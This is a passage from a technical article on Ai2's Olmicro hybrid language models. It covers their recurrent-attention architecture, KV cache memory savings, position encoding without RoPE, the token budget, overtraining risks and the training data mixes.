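| Question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

After pretraining, the hybrid was behind in code and question answering. It was ahead in every area after mid-training, and stayed ahead after the extension to long inputs. Ai2 had kept four benchmarks aside while developing Olmo 3. Of these, the mid-trained hybrid was well ahead on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU (43.1 against 36.6), and ahead on a collection of varied reasoning tasks (68.6 against 65.9). It was practically level on the other two, a code test and a mathematics test.

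The pretraining figures are cleaner evidence than the mid-training figures. For mid-training, Ai2 gave Olmo Hybrid the lightly filtered data of the larger Olmo 3 32B, doubled the batch size and merged two separate runs, so these changes may account for some of the improvement at that stage. Ai2 also pretrained each model only once, and a lead of 0.8 points in code is too small to mean much. The multiple-choice leads are more convincing because they are above three points both after pretraining and after mid-training. Since most of Olmo 3's layers have only a short window, the comparison doesn't show how Olmo Hybrid would do against a model with full attention in every layer.

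An advantage in the base model may also disappear after post-training. Ai2 put Olmo Hybrid through Olmo 3's post-training recipe, but only as a proof of concept. According to Ai2's model card, post-training for the hybrid's reasoning version stopped after training on example answers, whereas Olmo 3's continued with preference training and reinforcement learning. A fair comparison of long reasoning therefore has to use the earlier Olmo 3 version that stopped at the same stage, and it provides little evidence of how a fully post-trained hybrid would reason.

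### Smaller runs under matched conditions

To separate the architecture from everything else, Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers, purely recurrent models and hybrids in seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. All had the same data, optimizer settings and evaluation. They measured each model at five points, from 10 to 160 training tokens per parameter, which gave 35 measurements for each architecture. To these they fitted a standard formula for the loss $L$ of a model with $N$ parameters after $D$ tokens:

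$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. $A$ and $B$ set how much loss is added by limited parameters and limited data, respectively. With both exponents set to 0.22, the hybrid's $B$ was 83.7 and the transformer's 94.9, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The differences in $A$ and $E$ were too small to be sure of. Because the exponent is so small, the hybrid's 12% lower $B$ means that a transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to reduce the data term to the same value.

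Using a fit that leaves the exponents free, Ai2 projects that a hybrid would need 1.3 times fewer tokens than a transformer at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. The second figure is for a model far larger than those trained for the study. The fitted formula predicted the final loss of Olmo Hybrid 7B well (2.142, against a measured 2.136). But at $10^{22}$ operations, an amount of computation well within the range of today's models, the projected advantage in loss is 0.042 with a confidence interval from $-0.06$ to $0.14$, so it could be zero.

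The same runs tested several designs. The scores below are in bits per byte on easy versions of Ai2's benchmarks. A lower score is better because it means the model gave the correct answers a higher probability. All the hybrids here have three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

| Architecture | About 760M parameters | About 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.722 | 0.677 |
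| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Mamba2 hybrid | – | 0.698 |

A hybrid using Mamba2, a widely used recurrent layer with a simpler update, beat the transformer at most sizes but not at the largest. Spreading the attention layers evenly through the model worked better than grouping them in the middle, and the gap grew with model size. Merrill and colleagues suggest that even spacing gives every part of the network access to the whole text, whereas a cluster in the middle becomes a bottleneck.

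Merrill and colleagues use a theory that Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 to explain why the ability to follow swaps among five objects would help a model predict web pages. The theory treats language modeling as a huge number of separate small tasks, some common and most rare, each of which a model learns once it has seen enough relevant tokens. If the architecture can express a task, a small part of the network can solve it in general. Otherwise, the network has to approximate the solution with something like a lookup table, which takes more examples to learn. A more expressive architecture therefore learns more tasks from the same text. In the formula for the loss, this means a lower $B$ with the same exponents, as the runs showed.

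The savings in training text are better established than the explanation for them. The theory's agreement with the measurements is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the theory has several versions, some of which also predict a lower $A$ or $E$, and Merrill and colleagues chose the version that fits their measurements after seeing them. More seriously, as they point out, Gated DeltaNet scaled about as well without negative eigenvalues as with them, even though the version without them clearly failed at tracking state. If expressiveness were the main cause, removing them should have hurt scaling. They suggest that even the original layer may be able to express things a transformer can't, or that Gated DeltaNet has some other benefit, such as more stable training.

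### Olmicro's own design

Park reports that Ai2's technical report bases the choice of a hybrid on these savings. The five models have the following layers:

| Model | Gated DeltaNet layers | Full-attention layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275M | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 450M | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 810M | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 1.4B | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 2.7B | 24 | 6 | 30 |

The 450M and 810M models have the same number of layers, but the larger one is wider. This makes them convenient for studying the effect of width alone, as long as the checkpoints compared were trained on the same number of tokens. Between the other sizes, depth changes as well. The smallest model has only two attention layers, the fifth and the tenth, so it is feasible to examine every attention head.

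Besides its attention or Gated DeltaNet part, each layer has a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. In Olmicro, this part is eight times as wide as the token vector, compared with four times in the original 2017 transformer. Ai2 used the extra parameters for width rather than more layers because it found that adding depth slows small models more, both in training and in use. A processor has to compute layers one after another, but it can do the work within a wide layer in parallel.

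Ai2 set the head width to 128 in every model size. Designers of small models often use narrower heads to fit in more of them, but this limits each head. For a text of $n$ tokens, a head computes an $n \times n$ table of scores from queries and keys with only $d$ entries each, so the table has rank at most $d$ before the softmax. When $d$ is small, the head can't produce many patterns that might be useful. Wider heads avoid this bottleneck, but the model has fewer of them.

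Olmicro's attention layers also have a gate, which Olmo 3's do not. The layer computes a second vector from the token and applies the sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ to each entry, which gives numbers between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the attention output by these numbers, entry by entry. Values near 0 remove most of the corresponding entry, and values near 1 leave it almost unchanged. Park says Ai2 added the gate to make training more stable and to match the Gated DeltaNet layers, whose output already passes through a gate.

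The gates are the reason for a change in normalization, the operation that rescales a vector to a standard size. Olmo 3 normalizes only what each part of a layer, $f$, adds to the token vector $x$. Olmicro also normalizes what goes into it:

$$\text{Olmo 3: } x+\mathrm{Norm}(f(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{Olmicro: } x+\mathrm{Norm}(f(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$$

Since every part adds something, $x$ tends to get longer from layer to layer. If the additions are all the same length and point in unrelated directions, its length grows with the square root of their number. Near the top of the 2.7B model, after almost 60 additions, $x$ would be seven or eight times as long as a single addition. A gate that receives such large inputs saturates, meaning nearly all its entries are close to 0 or 1. At $z=6$, for instance, the sigmoid is 0.998 and its slope is about a hundred times smaller than at $z=0$, so training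 can hardly change the gate. Ai2 estimates in the appendix to its report that with Olmo 3's arrangement, most gates in the deep layers of the 2.7B model would be saturated before training began, while almost none would be with normalized inputs. The estimate covers only the starting values, and gates can still saturate later in training.

Ai2 left position encodings out of the attention layers because the recurrent layers already carry information about the order of the tokens. It also used four recurrent layers for every attention layer, up from three in Olmo Hybrid. Merrill and colleagues had compared ratios of one, three and seven to one. Seven to one was as good as three to one or better in models of up to 190 million parameters, and slightly worse from 600 million upwards. All three ratios clearly beat the transformer at the larger sizes. Four to one lies between two ratios that worked,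 so it probably lowers the quality of Olmicro's larger models only a little, although those test runs were far shorter than Olmicro's pretraining. With the new ratio, only one layer in five has to store keys and values for the whole text, instead of one in four.

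## Fitting long inputs into memory

A model uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens to generate each new one. Recomputing them each time would be very slow, so the program that runs the model stores them in the KV cache. This cache grows with every token, and with a long input it can take up more memory than the model's own weights.

### The KV cache at 64K tokens

At Olmicro's context length of 64K (65,536 tokens), the 2.7B model needs 1.55 GiB for its KV cache and recurrent memory together (a GiB is $2^{30}$ bytes, or about 1.07 billion). oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), an AI-written news item based on Ai2's announcement, compares this with 7.50 GiB for a model of the same size with attention in every layer.

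Both figures are easy to check. Dividing 7.50 GiB by 30 layers and 65,536 tokens gives 4,096 bytes per token in each layer. Olmicro's heads are 128 numbers wide, and a number usually takes two bytes, so 4,096 bytes are enough for eight heads:

$$2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 4{,}096$$

The first 2 stands for the key and the value, and the last for the two bytes. Eight is an inference from the totals, and the configuration files can confirm it. It agrees with a table by Merrill and colleagues, which gives 128 MiB for one layer with eight key-value heads of this width at 32K tokens. (A GiB is 1,024 MiB.) At 64K, that doubles to 256 MiB per layer:

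$$30 \times 65{,}536 \times 4{,}096 \text{ bytes} = 7.50 \text{ GiB}, \qquad 6 \times 65{,}536 \times 4{,}096 \text{ bytes} = 1.50 \text{ GiB}$$

The second sum is for Olmicro's six attention layers. The remaining 0.05 GiB holds the fixed-size memories of the 24 Gated DeltaNet layers, about 2 MiB each.

Park lists the totals for all five sizes and notes that they come from the released configuration, not from measurements. Calculating with the same 4,096 bytes gives all five totals, so the models probably all have eight key-value heads. The totals in the table below are Park's, and the other columns follow from the sums above.

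| Model | KV cache | Recurrent memory | Total at 64K | With attention in every layer | Weights at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275M | 512 MiB | 8 MiB | 520 MiB | 2.50 GiB | 0.5 GiB |
| 450M | 768 MiB | 12 MiB | 780 MiB | 3.75 GiB | 0.8 GiB |
| 810M | 768 MiB | 24 MiB | 792 MiB | 3.75 GiB | 1.5 GiB |
| 1.4B | 1.00 GiB | about 32 MiB | 1.03 GiB | 5.00 GiB | 2.6 GiB |
| 2.7B | 1.50 GiB | about 48 MiB | 1.55 GiB | 7.50 GiB | 5.0 GiB |

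The size of the cache depends on the number of attention layers and not on the width of the model, so the 450M and 810M models have caches of the same size. The cache also shrinks more slowly than the weights as the models get smaller. The smallest model needs about as much memory for a full-length input as for its weights, and it would need five times as much for the input if every layer used attention.

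Olmicro's memory savings are larger against a model with full attention in every layer than against the many models that already limit what most of their layers store. According to Merrill and colleagues' table, one of Olmo 3's sliding-window layers takes only 16 MiB with eight key-value heads, however long the text is. If the 24 recurrent layers of Olmicro 2.7B were sliding-window layers like these, the total at 64K would be 1.88 GiB, only a third of a GiB more than with recurrence. The reason to prefer recurrence to sliding windows must therefore be how well the model works, which the comparison of Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3 helps to assess.

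### What the saving is worth

The saving can determine whether a long document fits in memory on a laptop or a home graphics card. At full context length, the weights and context memory of Olmicro 2.7B take about 6.6 GiB, compared with 12.5 GiB for the all-attention version. Only Olmicro fits on an 8 GiB card, with a little room left for the program's working memory. Many people also compress the weights to 4 bits per number to run a model at home. This would shrink the weights to about 1.3 GiB, so even in Olmicro the context would take more memory than the weights.

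A server that handles many requests at once gains more, because the requests share one copy of the weights but each needs its own cache. 80 GiB of memory can hold about 48 full-length requests to Olmicro 2.7B, compared with 10 to the all-attention version. Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026), a Japanese summary of the announcement, mentions this use and reinforcement learning, where a training program generates many long answers in parallel.

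Long answers fill the cache just as long inputs do. Each generated token adds 24 KiB in Olmicro 2.7B, compared with 120 KiB if all 30 layers used attention, so an answer of 32,000 tokens adds 750 MiB instead of 3.7 GiB. Cache size also affects speed, because the processor has to read the whole cache and the weights to produce each token. For a single request at full length, Olmicro has about half as much to read as an all-attention version would, and for ten such requests together about a quarter as much, because the processor reads the weights once for all ten. The actual speedup is likely to be smaller, since reading memory is only part of generating a token.

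The hybrid design saves little memory on short inputs. At 2,048 tokens, Olmicro 2.7B needs 96 MiB of context memory and the all-attention version needs 240 MiB, a difference of less than 3% of the size of the weights. Both need the same amount at 512 tokens, and below that the hybrid needs slightly more because its recurrent memories take up their full size from the first token.

Recurrent layers can also interfere with other methods for speeding up a model, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. In an attention layer, the program can remove a rejected token by deleting its key and value from the cache. A recurrent layer has already mixed the token into its memory, so the program has to restore an earlier saved copy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from post-training, reports that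 speculative decoding brings little benefit for Qwen3.5, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer.

A hybrid model's memory use still grows with input length. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* says recurrent layers avoid attention's quadratic scaling, but Olmicro's remaining attention layers still have it. At a million tokens, the six attention layers in the 2.7B model would need 24 GiB of memory.

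### Why attention needs positions

Even with enough memory, a model can fail on inputs longer than those it was trained on. In many models, this happens because of how the attention layers encode word order.

In the attention formula, a token's weight depends only on its key and the query. The formula doesn't include the token's position, so a head in the first layer of a transformer would produce the same output at the question mark in "Did the dog chase the cat?" as in "Did the cat chase the dog?" It would average the same values with the same weights in both cases.

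Most current models solve this with rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair that turns by $\theta$ per token, the rotation at position $m$ is

$$R_m=\begin{pmatrix}\cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta\\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta\end{pmatrix}$$

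and the score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ becomes

$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k)=q^\top R_{n-m}\,k$$

The two rotations partly cancel, leaving a rotation that depends only on the distance between the tokens. If the query and the key are both $(1,0)$ and $\theta$ is 0.1, the score is 0.98 for tokens two positions apart, whether they are the third and fifth tokens or the 1,003rd and 1,005th. For tokens 30 positions apart, it is $-0.99$.

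One pair would not be enough, because the arrow returns to the same angle after each full turn. RoPE therefore gives each pair its own speed. In the original version, pair $j$ of a head of width $d$ turns by

$$\theta_j=10{,}000^{-2j/d}$$

radians per token, with $j$ running from 0 to $d/2-1$. In a head of width 128, the fastest of the 64 pairs turns by a full radian (57°) at every token, which separates neighboring tokens clearly. The slowest needs about 54,000 tokens for one full turn, so it can distinguish long distances.

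The slow pairs cause the trouble with longer inputs. In passages of 8,192 tokens, the slowest pair turns by at most about 54°, and 14 of the 64 pairs do not complete a full turn. At 65,536 tokens, the slowest pair completes a full turn. Most of those angles never occurred in training, so the model has not learned to produce sensible scores for them.

The simplest remedy is to divide every position by eight, which squeezes 65,536 positions into the range the model was trained on. But this also slows the fast pairs, which makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart. YaRN, which Bowen Peng and colleagues published in 2023, leaves the fastest pairs unchanged, slows the slowest by the full factor, and blends the two treatments for those in between. It also makes the attention weights slightly more concentrated, to compensate for their being spread over more tokens. Ai2 used YaRN to extend Olmo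 3.

### Leaving the encoding out

Transformers can also work without any position encoding, because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In "Did the dog chase the cat?", "chase" comes after "dog" but before "cat", so the first layer can give it a different vector than in "Did the cat chase the dog?", and later layers can use the difference. In 2022, Adi Haviv and colleagues found that transformer language models trained without position encodings performed nearly as well as ordinary ones, and that a token's position could be read from their internal vectors. A year later, Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues compared several encodings with none at all on small reasoning tasks, and the models without one did best on problems longer than those in training.

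Yoav Gelberg and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2025 in a method called DroPE. They argue that position encodings help a model learn faster at first but later prevent it from handling longer inputs. DroPE therefore trains the model with RoPE, then removes RoPE and continues training briefly so the model can adjust.

In a hybrid, attention has a better source of information about order. A recurrent layer processes tokens in sequence, and its memory depends on their order. If a text says that a door was closed and then opened, the memory holds a different value than if the door was opened and then closed. The first four layers of every Olmicro model are recurrent, so the token vectors can already carry information about order when they reach the first attention layer. For this reason, Merrill and colleagues expected DroPE to suit hybrids. They removed RoPE from Olmo Hybrid after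 mid-training and, for comparison, also extended the same model with YaRN.

The results were tested on RULER, a benchmark of artificial tasks that can be made as long as needed. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes it as 13 tasks in four categories. In retrieval tasks, the model must find one or more facts hidden in a long text. Multi-hop tracing requires it to follow a chain, such as variables that take their values from one another. Aggregation tasks require it to collect information from the whole input, for instance to find the most common words. The fourth category is question answering.

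| Input length in tokens | Olmo 3 with YaRN | Olmo Hybrid with YaRN | Olmo Hybrid with DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 8K | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| 16K | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32K | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| 64K | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

At 64K, the hybrid with DroPE leads Olmo 3 with YaRN by 14.1 points. The hybrid leads by 6.0 points when both models use YaRN, and switching it to DroPE adds the other 8.1. The 6.0-point lead supports recurrent layers over sliding windows, since both models have full attention in every fourth layer, but some of it may come from the hybrid's slightly different mid-training. The 8.1-point gain can be attributed to DroPE more confidently because it comes from comparing two versions of the same model. Up to 16K, however, YaRN scores 0.6 to 1.6 points higher than DroPE. Merrill and colleagues did not extend Olmo 3 with DroPE, so their results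 don't show whether hybrids benefit from it more than transformers do.

Olmicro goes further than Olmo Hybrid and uses no position encoding at any stage. Park notes that the architecture therefore stays the same through all three stages, with no frequencies to readjust for longer inputs. This is useful for research with checkpoints because a change in behavior during Olmicro's long-context stage must come from the training, whereas in Olmo Hybrid it could also come from the removal of RoPE.

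The success of DroPE in Olmo Hybrid only indirectly supports training Olmicro without RoPE. Olmo Hybrid had RoPE throughout pretraining, when Gelberg and colleagues believe it helps most. Olmicro relies on its recurrent layers to fill that role from the start. Testing whether they fill it completely would require training a second Olmicro with RoPE.

### Accepting 64K tokens and using them

A model without position encodings will accept an input of almost any length if there is enough memory, but this is little evidence that it can use the input well. Mai and Attia recall that earlier long-context models failed fairly simple tests of finding one fact in a long text, even when the text was within the length they supported.

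In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues found that four minor design choices in ordinary transformers affect accuracy on long inputs. Each model in the study trained on a trillion tokens and then a further 50 billion, according to Ai2. None of the models was a hybrid, so the finding may not apply to Olmicro, but it is a good reason to test a new design directly.

Ai2 tested Olmicro at 32,768 tokens on RULER and on HELMET, which covers in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the input), retrieval and question answering. HELMET's tasks are closer to what people do with long inputs, while RULER makes it easier to see which ability a model lacks. Local Model Watch reports that Olmicro did better on these tests than many base models of similar size. oaoage adds that newer hybrids, including Qwen3.5, have higher overall long-context scores. Neither source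 gives scores or names the models Olmicro beat, so they show roughly where it ranks but not how large the gaps are. Readers can look for those details in the evaluation results Ai2 released with the models.

Qwen3.5's lead could have several causes. One in four of its layers is an attention layer, compared with one in five in Olmicro, and attention layers are the ones that can recall exact details. *What Broke & Why* reports that three recurrent layers per attention layer worked best in tests, and that a model with seven loses recall. Olmicro has four, which is much closer to three than to seven, so the difference in ratio seems unlikely to explain a large gap. Qwen3.5 was also trained on different data, which outsiders cannot examine, and this may well matter more.

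A result at 32K also covers only half of Olmicro's range. Between 32K and 64K, the RULER score fell by 8.0 points for Olmo 3 and by 1.2 for Olmo Hybrid with DroPE. Olmicro's design is closer to the second, but its models are much smaller, and the 275M version has only two attention layers for finding a detail among 65,536 tokens. Anyone planning to use the full length should test the chosen size at that length, with relevant facts at different points in the input.

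For work with short inputs, a checkpoint from before long-input training may be the better choice. Extending Olmo Hybrid to long inputs lowered its mathematics score from 61.2 to 55.1, and extending Olmo 3 lowered its score from 59.8 to 54.6. Scores on the other task groups changed by at most 1.2 points. Olmicro went through the same kind of extension, and researchers can use its mid-training checkpoints to check whether its mathematics score also fell.

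## Setting the training budget

Ai2 set the length of Olmicro's pretraining with one rule: 2,000 tokens for every parameter outside the embeddings, the table from which a model takes the first vector for each token. Park gives this rule and the token counts below from the technical report. The 2.7B model has about 2.54 billion parameters outside its embeddings, which gives

$$2{,}000 \times 2.535 \text{ billion} = 5.07 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

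Mid-training and long-context extension then add 200 billion tokens at every size.

| Model | Parameters outside the embeddings | Pretraining tokens | Total tokens | Total tokens per such parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275M | 0.21 billion | 423 billion | 623 billion | 2,950 |
| 450M | 0.38 billion | 754 billion | 954 billion | 2,530 |
| 810M | 0.71 billion | 1.42 trillion | 1.62 trillion | 2,280 |
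| 1.4B | 1.30 billion | 2.59 trillion | 2.79 trillion | 2,150 |
| 2.7B | 2.54 billion | 5.07 trillion | 5.27 trillion | 2,080 |

The non-embedding parameter counts in the table come from dividing the pretraining tokens by 2,000. By these counts, embeddings make up about 23% of the smallest model's parameters but only 6% of the largest's. Looking up a token's vector takes almost no computation, so the other parameters are a better measure of a model's size for training. If the same rule had included all parameters, the smallest model would have been given 550 billion tokens, noticeably more text per non-embedding parameter than the largest.

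### Far past the compute-optimal point

The best-known guideline for training length, from the 2022 Chinchilla study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, is a hundred times lower. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the guideline as roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

Chinchilla's question was how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer who doubles the size has to halve the text. The loss formula that Merrill and colleagues fitted to their small runs, $E+A/N^a+B/D^b$, shows where the best balance lies. If the two exponents are equal, the loss for a given $ND$ is lowest when

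$$\frac{D}{N}=\left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/a}$$

The best ratio is then the same for small and large budgets, but it depends on $A$ and $B$, which change with the data, the architecture and the optimizer. Merrill and colleagues found a lower $B$ for hybrids. With that $B$ and the same $A$, a hybrid's best ratio would be a little over half that of a transformer.

Some recent work uses ratios below Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) arrives at about 4.6 in small runs and attributes the difference to data, architecture and optimizer. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses 10.5, from the scaling laws of nanochat, a small open training project. Olmicro's models may therefore be trained on several hundred times the optimal number of tokens, although these ratios come from smaller experiments and methods of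 counting parameters vary.

With the same computation, training on 20 tokens per parameter instead of 2,000 means using ten times the parameters and a tenth of the text. In place of Olmicro 2.7B, Ai2 could have pretrained a model with 25 billion parameters on 507 billion tokens. According to Chinchilla's scaling laws, that model would predict text better. But it would also need ten times as much computation to process or generate each token after training, and its weights alone would take up about 47 GiB. Chinchilla's optimum leaves out the resources needed to run the model, which matter for Olmicro because people will run its models repeatedly on modest hardware.

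Commercial developers have the same reason to train small models for a long time. Springer and colleagues mention Llama 2 7B, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, close to Olmicro's ratio.

The additional text helps less and less. If the exponent of 0.22 from Merrill and colleagues' runs still applies at this length, a hundred times more text reduces the data term of the loss to 36% of its former value, and the last doubling reduces it by only 14%. Their runs stopped at 160 tokens per parameter, so the returns at 2,000 could be better or worse.

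### Overtraining

Long pretraining may also have a hidden drawback. Springer and colleagues took pretraining checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo-1B and OLMo-2-7B and LLM360's Amber-7B. They fine-tuned each checkpoint (trained it further on a smaller data set) either to follow instructions or to answer questions about images, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint. Then they tested the resulting models on the new task and on ten general benchmarks.

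The OLMo-1B base model kept improving up to the end of its 3 trillion training tokens. But after instruction tuning, the last checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.3 trillion checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on the science questions of ARC. Its overall performance had dropped to that of the 1.5 trillion checkpoint. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and say it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. When the models were tuned to work with images, later checkpoints did better on the new task but lost more of their general abilities. The researchers saw no such decline in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens.

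For OLMo-1B, 2.5 trillion tokens is about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Olmicro's models finish pretraining at between 1,500 and 1,900, counting embedding parameters in both cases. If the start of the decline depends on this ratio, Olmicro stops somewhat short of it. If it depends on the total number of tokens, the 1.4B model just reaches that point and the 2.7B model trains on twice as many tokens.

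Checkpoints from a single run are imperfect evidence because the learning rate falls as the token count rises. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters harmed text prediction more in models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, the extra damage outweighed the improvement in the base model. Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well.

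*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes catastrophic overtraining to the falling learning rate instead of the number of tokens. Its explanation uses sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around the model's current parameters. In the simplest case, the loss is a valley with curvature $\lambda$, and a training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, so every step overshoots by more than the last and training cannot settle there. Lowering the learning rate lets training settle in narrower valleys, where the model gets worse quickly when fine-tuning moves its parameters.

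Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of five models during pretraining. Two of these, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had a constant learning rate for most of the run and a decay at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant part and rose steeply once the decay began. In SmolLM3, forgetting in fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation and that most of their experiments used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

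Token count alone does not easily explain the timing in SmolLM3. But Springer and colleagues trained all their small models to a final learning rate of zero, and the longer runs still produced more fragile models. The two results may be compatible because a longer run spends more steps at low learning rates.

Both findings matter for Olmicro because Ai2 lowered its learning rate to zero three times. Rofin and colleagues advise fine-tuning with the smallest learning rate that still teaches the task. They also cite work by Watts and colleagues on shortening the learning-rate decay in pretraining, and by Yano and colleagues on leaving it out. Anyone fine-tuning Olmicro can try something similar by starting from a checkpoint saved before the decay.

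Olmicro is also well suited to testing these explanations. If the decline depends on the number of tokens, only the two largest models should show it, because only they train on more than 2.5 trillion. If the cause is the ratio or the learning rate, all five should show it at about the same fraction of their pretraining, provided their schedules have the same shape. Distinguishing the ratio from the learning rate would require extra runs that lower the learning rate to zero from earlier checkpoints.

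### A fixed ratio or a fixed number of tokens

Every Pythia model trains on 300 billion tokens. That is 25 tokens per parameter for the 12-billion-parameter model, close to Chinchilla's ratio, and about 4,300 for the 70-million-parameter model, a higher ratio than any Olmicro model's. By the end of training, the largest Pythia model could therefore still improve a lot with more text, while the smallest could improve only a little.

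Ai2 held the ratio constant instead. With equal exponents, putting $D=2{,}000N$ into the loss formula gives

$$L=E+\frac{A+B/2{,}000^{a}}{N^{a}}$$

The loss then falls along a single smooth curve as the models get larger, which makes it easier to predict a larger model's loss from smaller ones. With Pythia's fixed $D$, the data term is the same for every model size. Pythia's design is better for isolating the effect of size, while Olmicro's is better for measuring how a whole recipe improves with a larger budget.

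Since $D$ is proportional to $N$, training computation grows with the square of model size, so a model twice as large takes four times as many operations. Each step up in size in Olmicro multiplies the total by about three to four.

The ratio of training tokens to non-embedding parameters is constant only in pretraining. Mid-training supplies about 470 curated tokens per non-embedding parameter in the smallest model, but only 39 in the largest. If the curated text raises mathematics scores, for instance, it may raise them more in the small models and make the effect of size look weaker than it is. Researchers who want to compare the models at equal ratios should use the checkpoints from the end of pretraining.

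A fixed ratio of tokens to parameters also limits how large the suite's models can be. Ai2's pretraining data comes to about 6 trillion tokens, enough for a 3-billion-parameter model at 2,000 tokens per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model would need 14 trillion. Ai2 could have repeated the data to train larger models, but those models would then have differed from the smaller ones in repetition as well as in size.

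There is more open text than this. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin team began its latest large run with 152 open data sets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates and benchmark answers left about 23 trillion, enough at Olmicro's ratio for a model with more than 11 billion parameters. Some of that text is of fairly low quality, though Held considers it useful. The cap near 3 billion parameters therefore results from Ai2's selection of text and the ratio it chose.

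### The three stages and their data

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 in the same three stages as Olmicro, on about 6 trillion, 100 billion and up to 100 billion tokens respectively. These amounts are so close to Olmicro's that Ai2 probably reused Olmo 3's data or a similar version of it. The released training configurations list the exact files, and Ai2's report on Olmo 3 describes how Ai2 made the original mixes.

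The pretraining data, Dolma 3 Mix, comes largely from the kinds of sources other open projects use. Ai2 added a large set of academic PDFs, converted to plain text with its own software, olmOCR. It also searched the whole collection for duplicates, because repeated copies take up training time and make a model more likely to memorize them. Duplicates can be common. By Held's figures, 2.33 billion of Marin's 18.7 billion documents were duplicates, or about one in eight.

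After cleaning, Ai2 had a pool of 9 trillion tokens, from which it composed the 6-trillion-token mix. It chose each source's share within the limits of how much text the source could supply, and it repeated better documents more often. A single document in the pool may therefore appear several times in training, so it is better to count how often a fact occurs in the mix than in the pool.

A team can find good proportions by experiment. The Marin team, for example, sorted its documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of those groups, and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark scores from each group's share of the mixture.

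For mid-training, Ai2 created Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix by selecting 100 billion tokens from a pool of 2 trillion to improve code, mathematics and question answering. Ai2's researchers tested individual sources in small experiments, then tested whole mixes, including how well the resulting models responded to post-training. They deliberately included examples of step-by-step reasoning and instructions paired with answers. If Olmicro's mid-training data contains the same material, its finished base models have already been trained on some of what post-training usually teaches. Researchers studying what post-training adds should then also examine a checkpoint from before mid-training.

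Long-context extension requires long documents, since a model can't learn to connect distant passages from short texts placed one after another. Ai2's collection of academic PDFs is especially useful here because it has 22.3 million documents of more than 8,000 tokens. Of these, 4.5 million exceed 32,000 tokens, and this longer group averages about 84,000, more than Olmicro's full context length. In this stage, Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 50 billion tokens and the larger one on 100 billion. It used 100 billion for every Olmicro model, which is a large amount for their size.

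Benchmark questions can also slip into the training text at every stage. Ai2 published a program for finding such overlaps when it released Olmo 3. The Marin team removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, which took out only 13.66 billion tokens. Exact matching misses reworded questions, so overlap with the training data can still raise a model's score.

### Restarting the optimizer

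A high learning rate lets a model learn quickly but keeps its parameters jumping around a good solution. Lowering the rate lets them settle, which usually reduces the loss. In Olmicro, the rate reaches zero at the end of every stage, and the optimizer then starts afresh. Park notes that Ai2 instead trained Olmo 3 in one continuous path, carrying the optimizer's values from each stage into the next.

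Olmicro's arrangement makes it easier to branch off new mid-training runs. The learning rate also finishes decaying by the end of each stage, so researchers can measure how the next stage changes a settled model.

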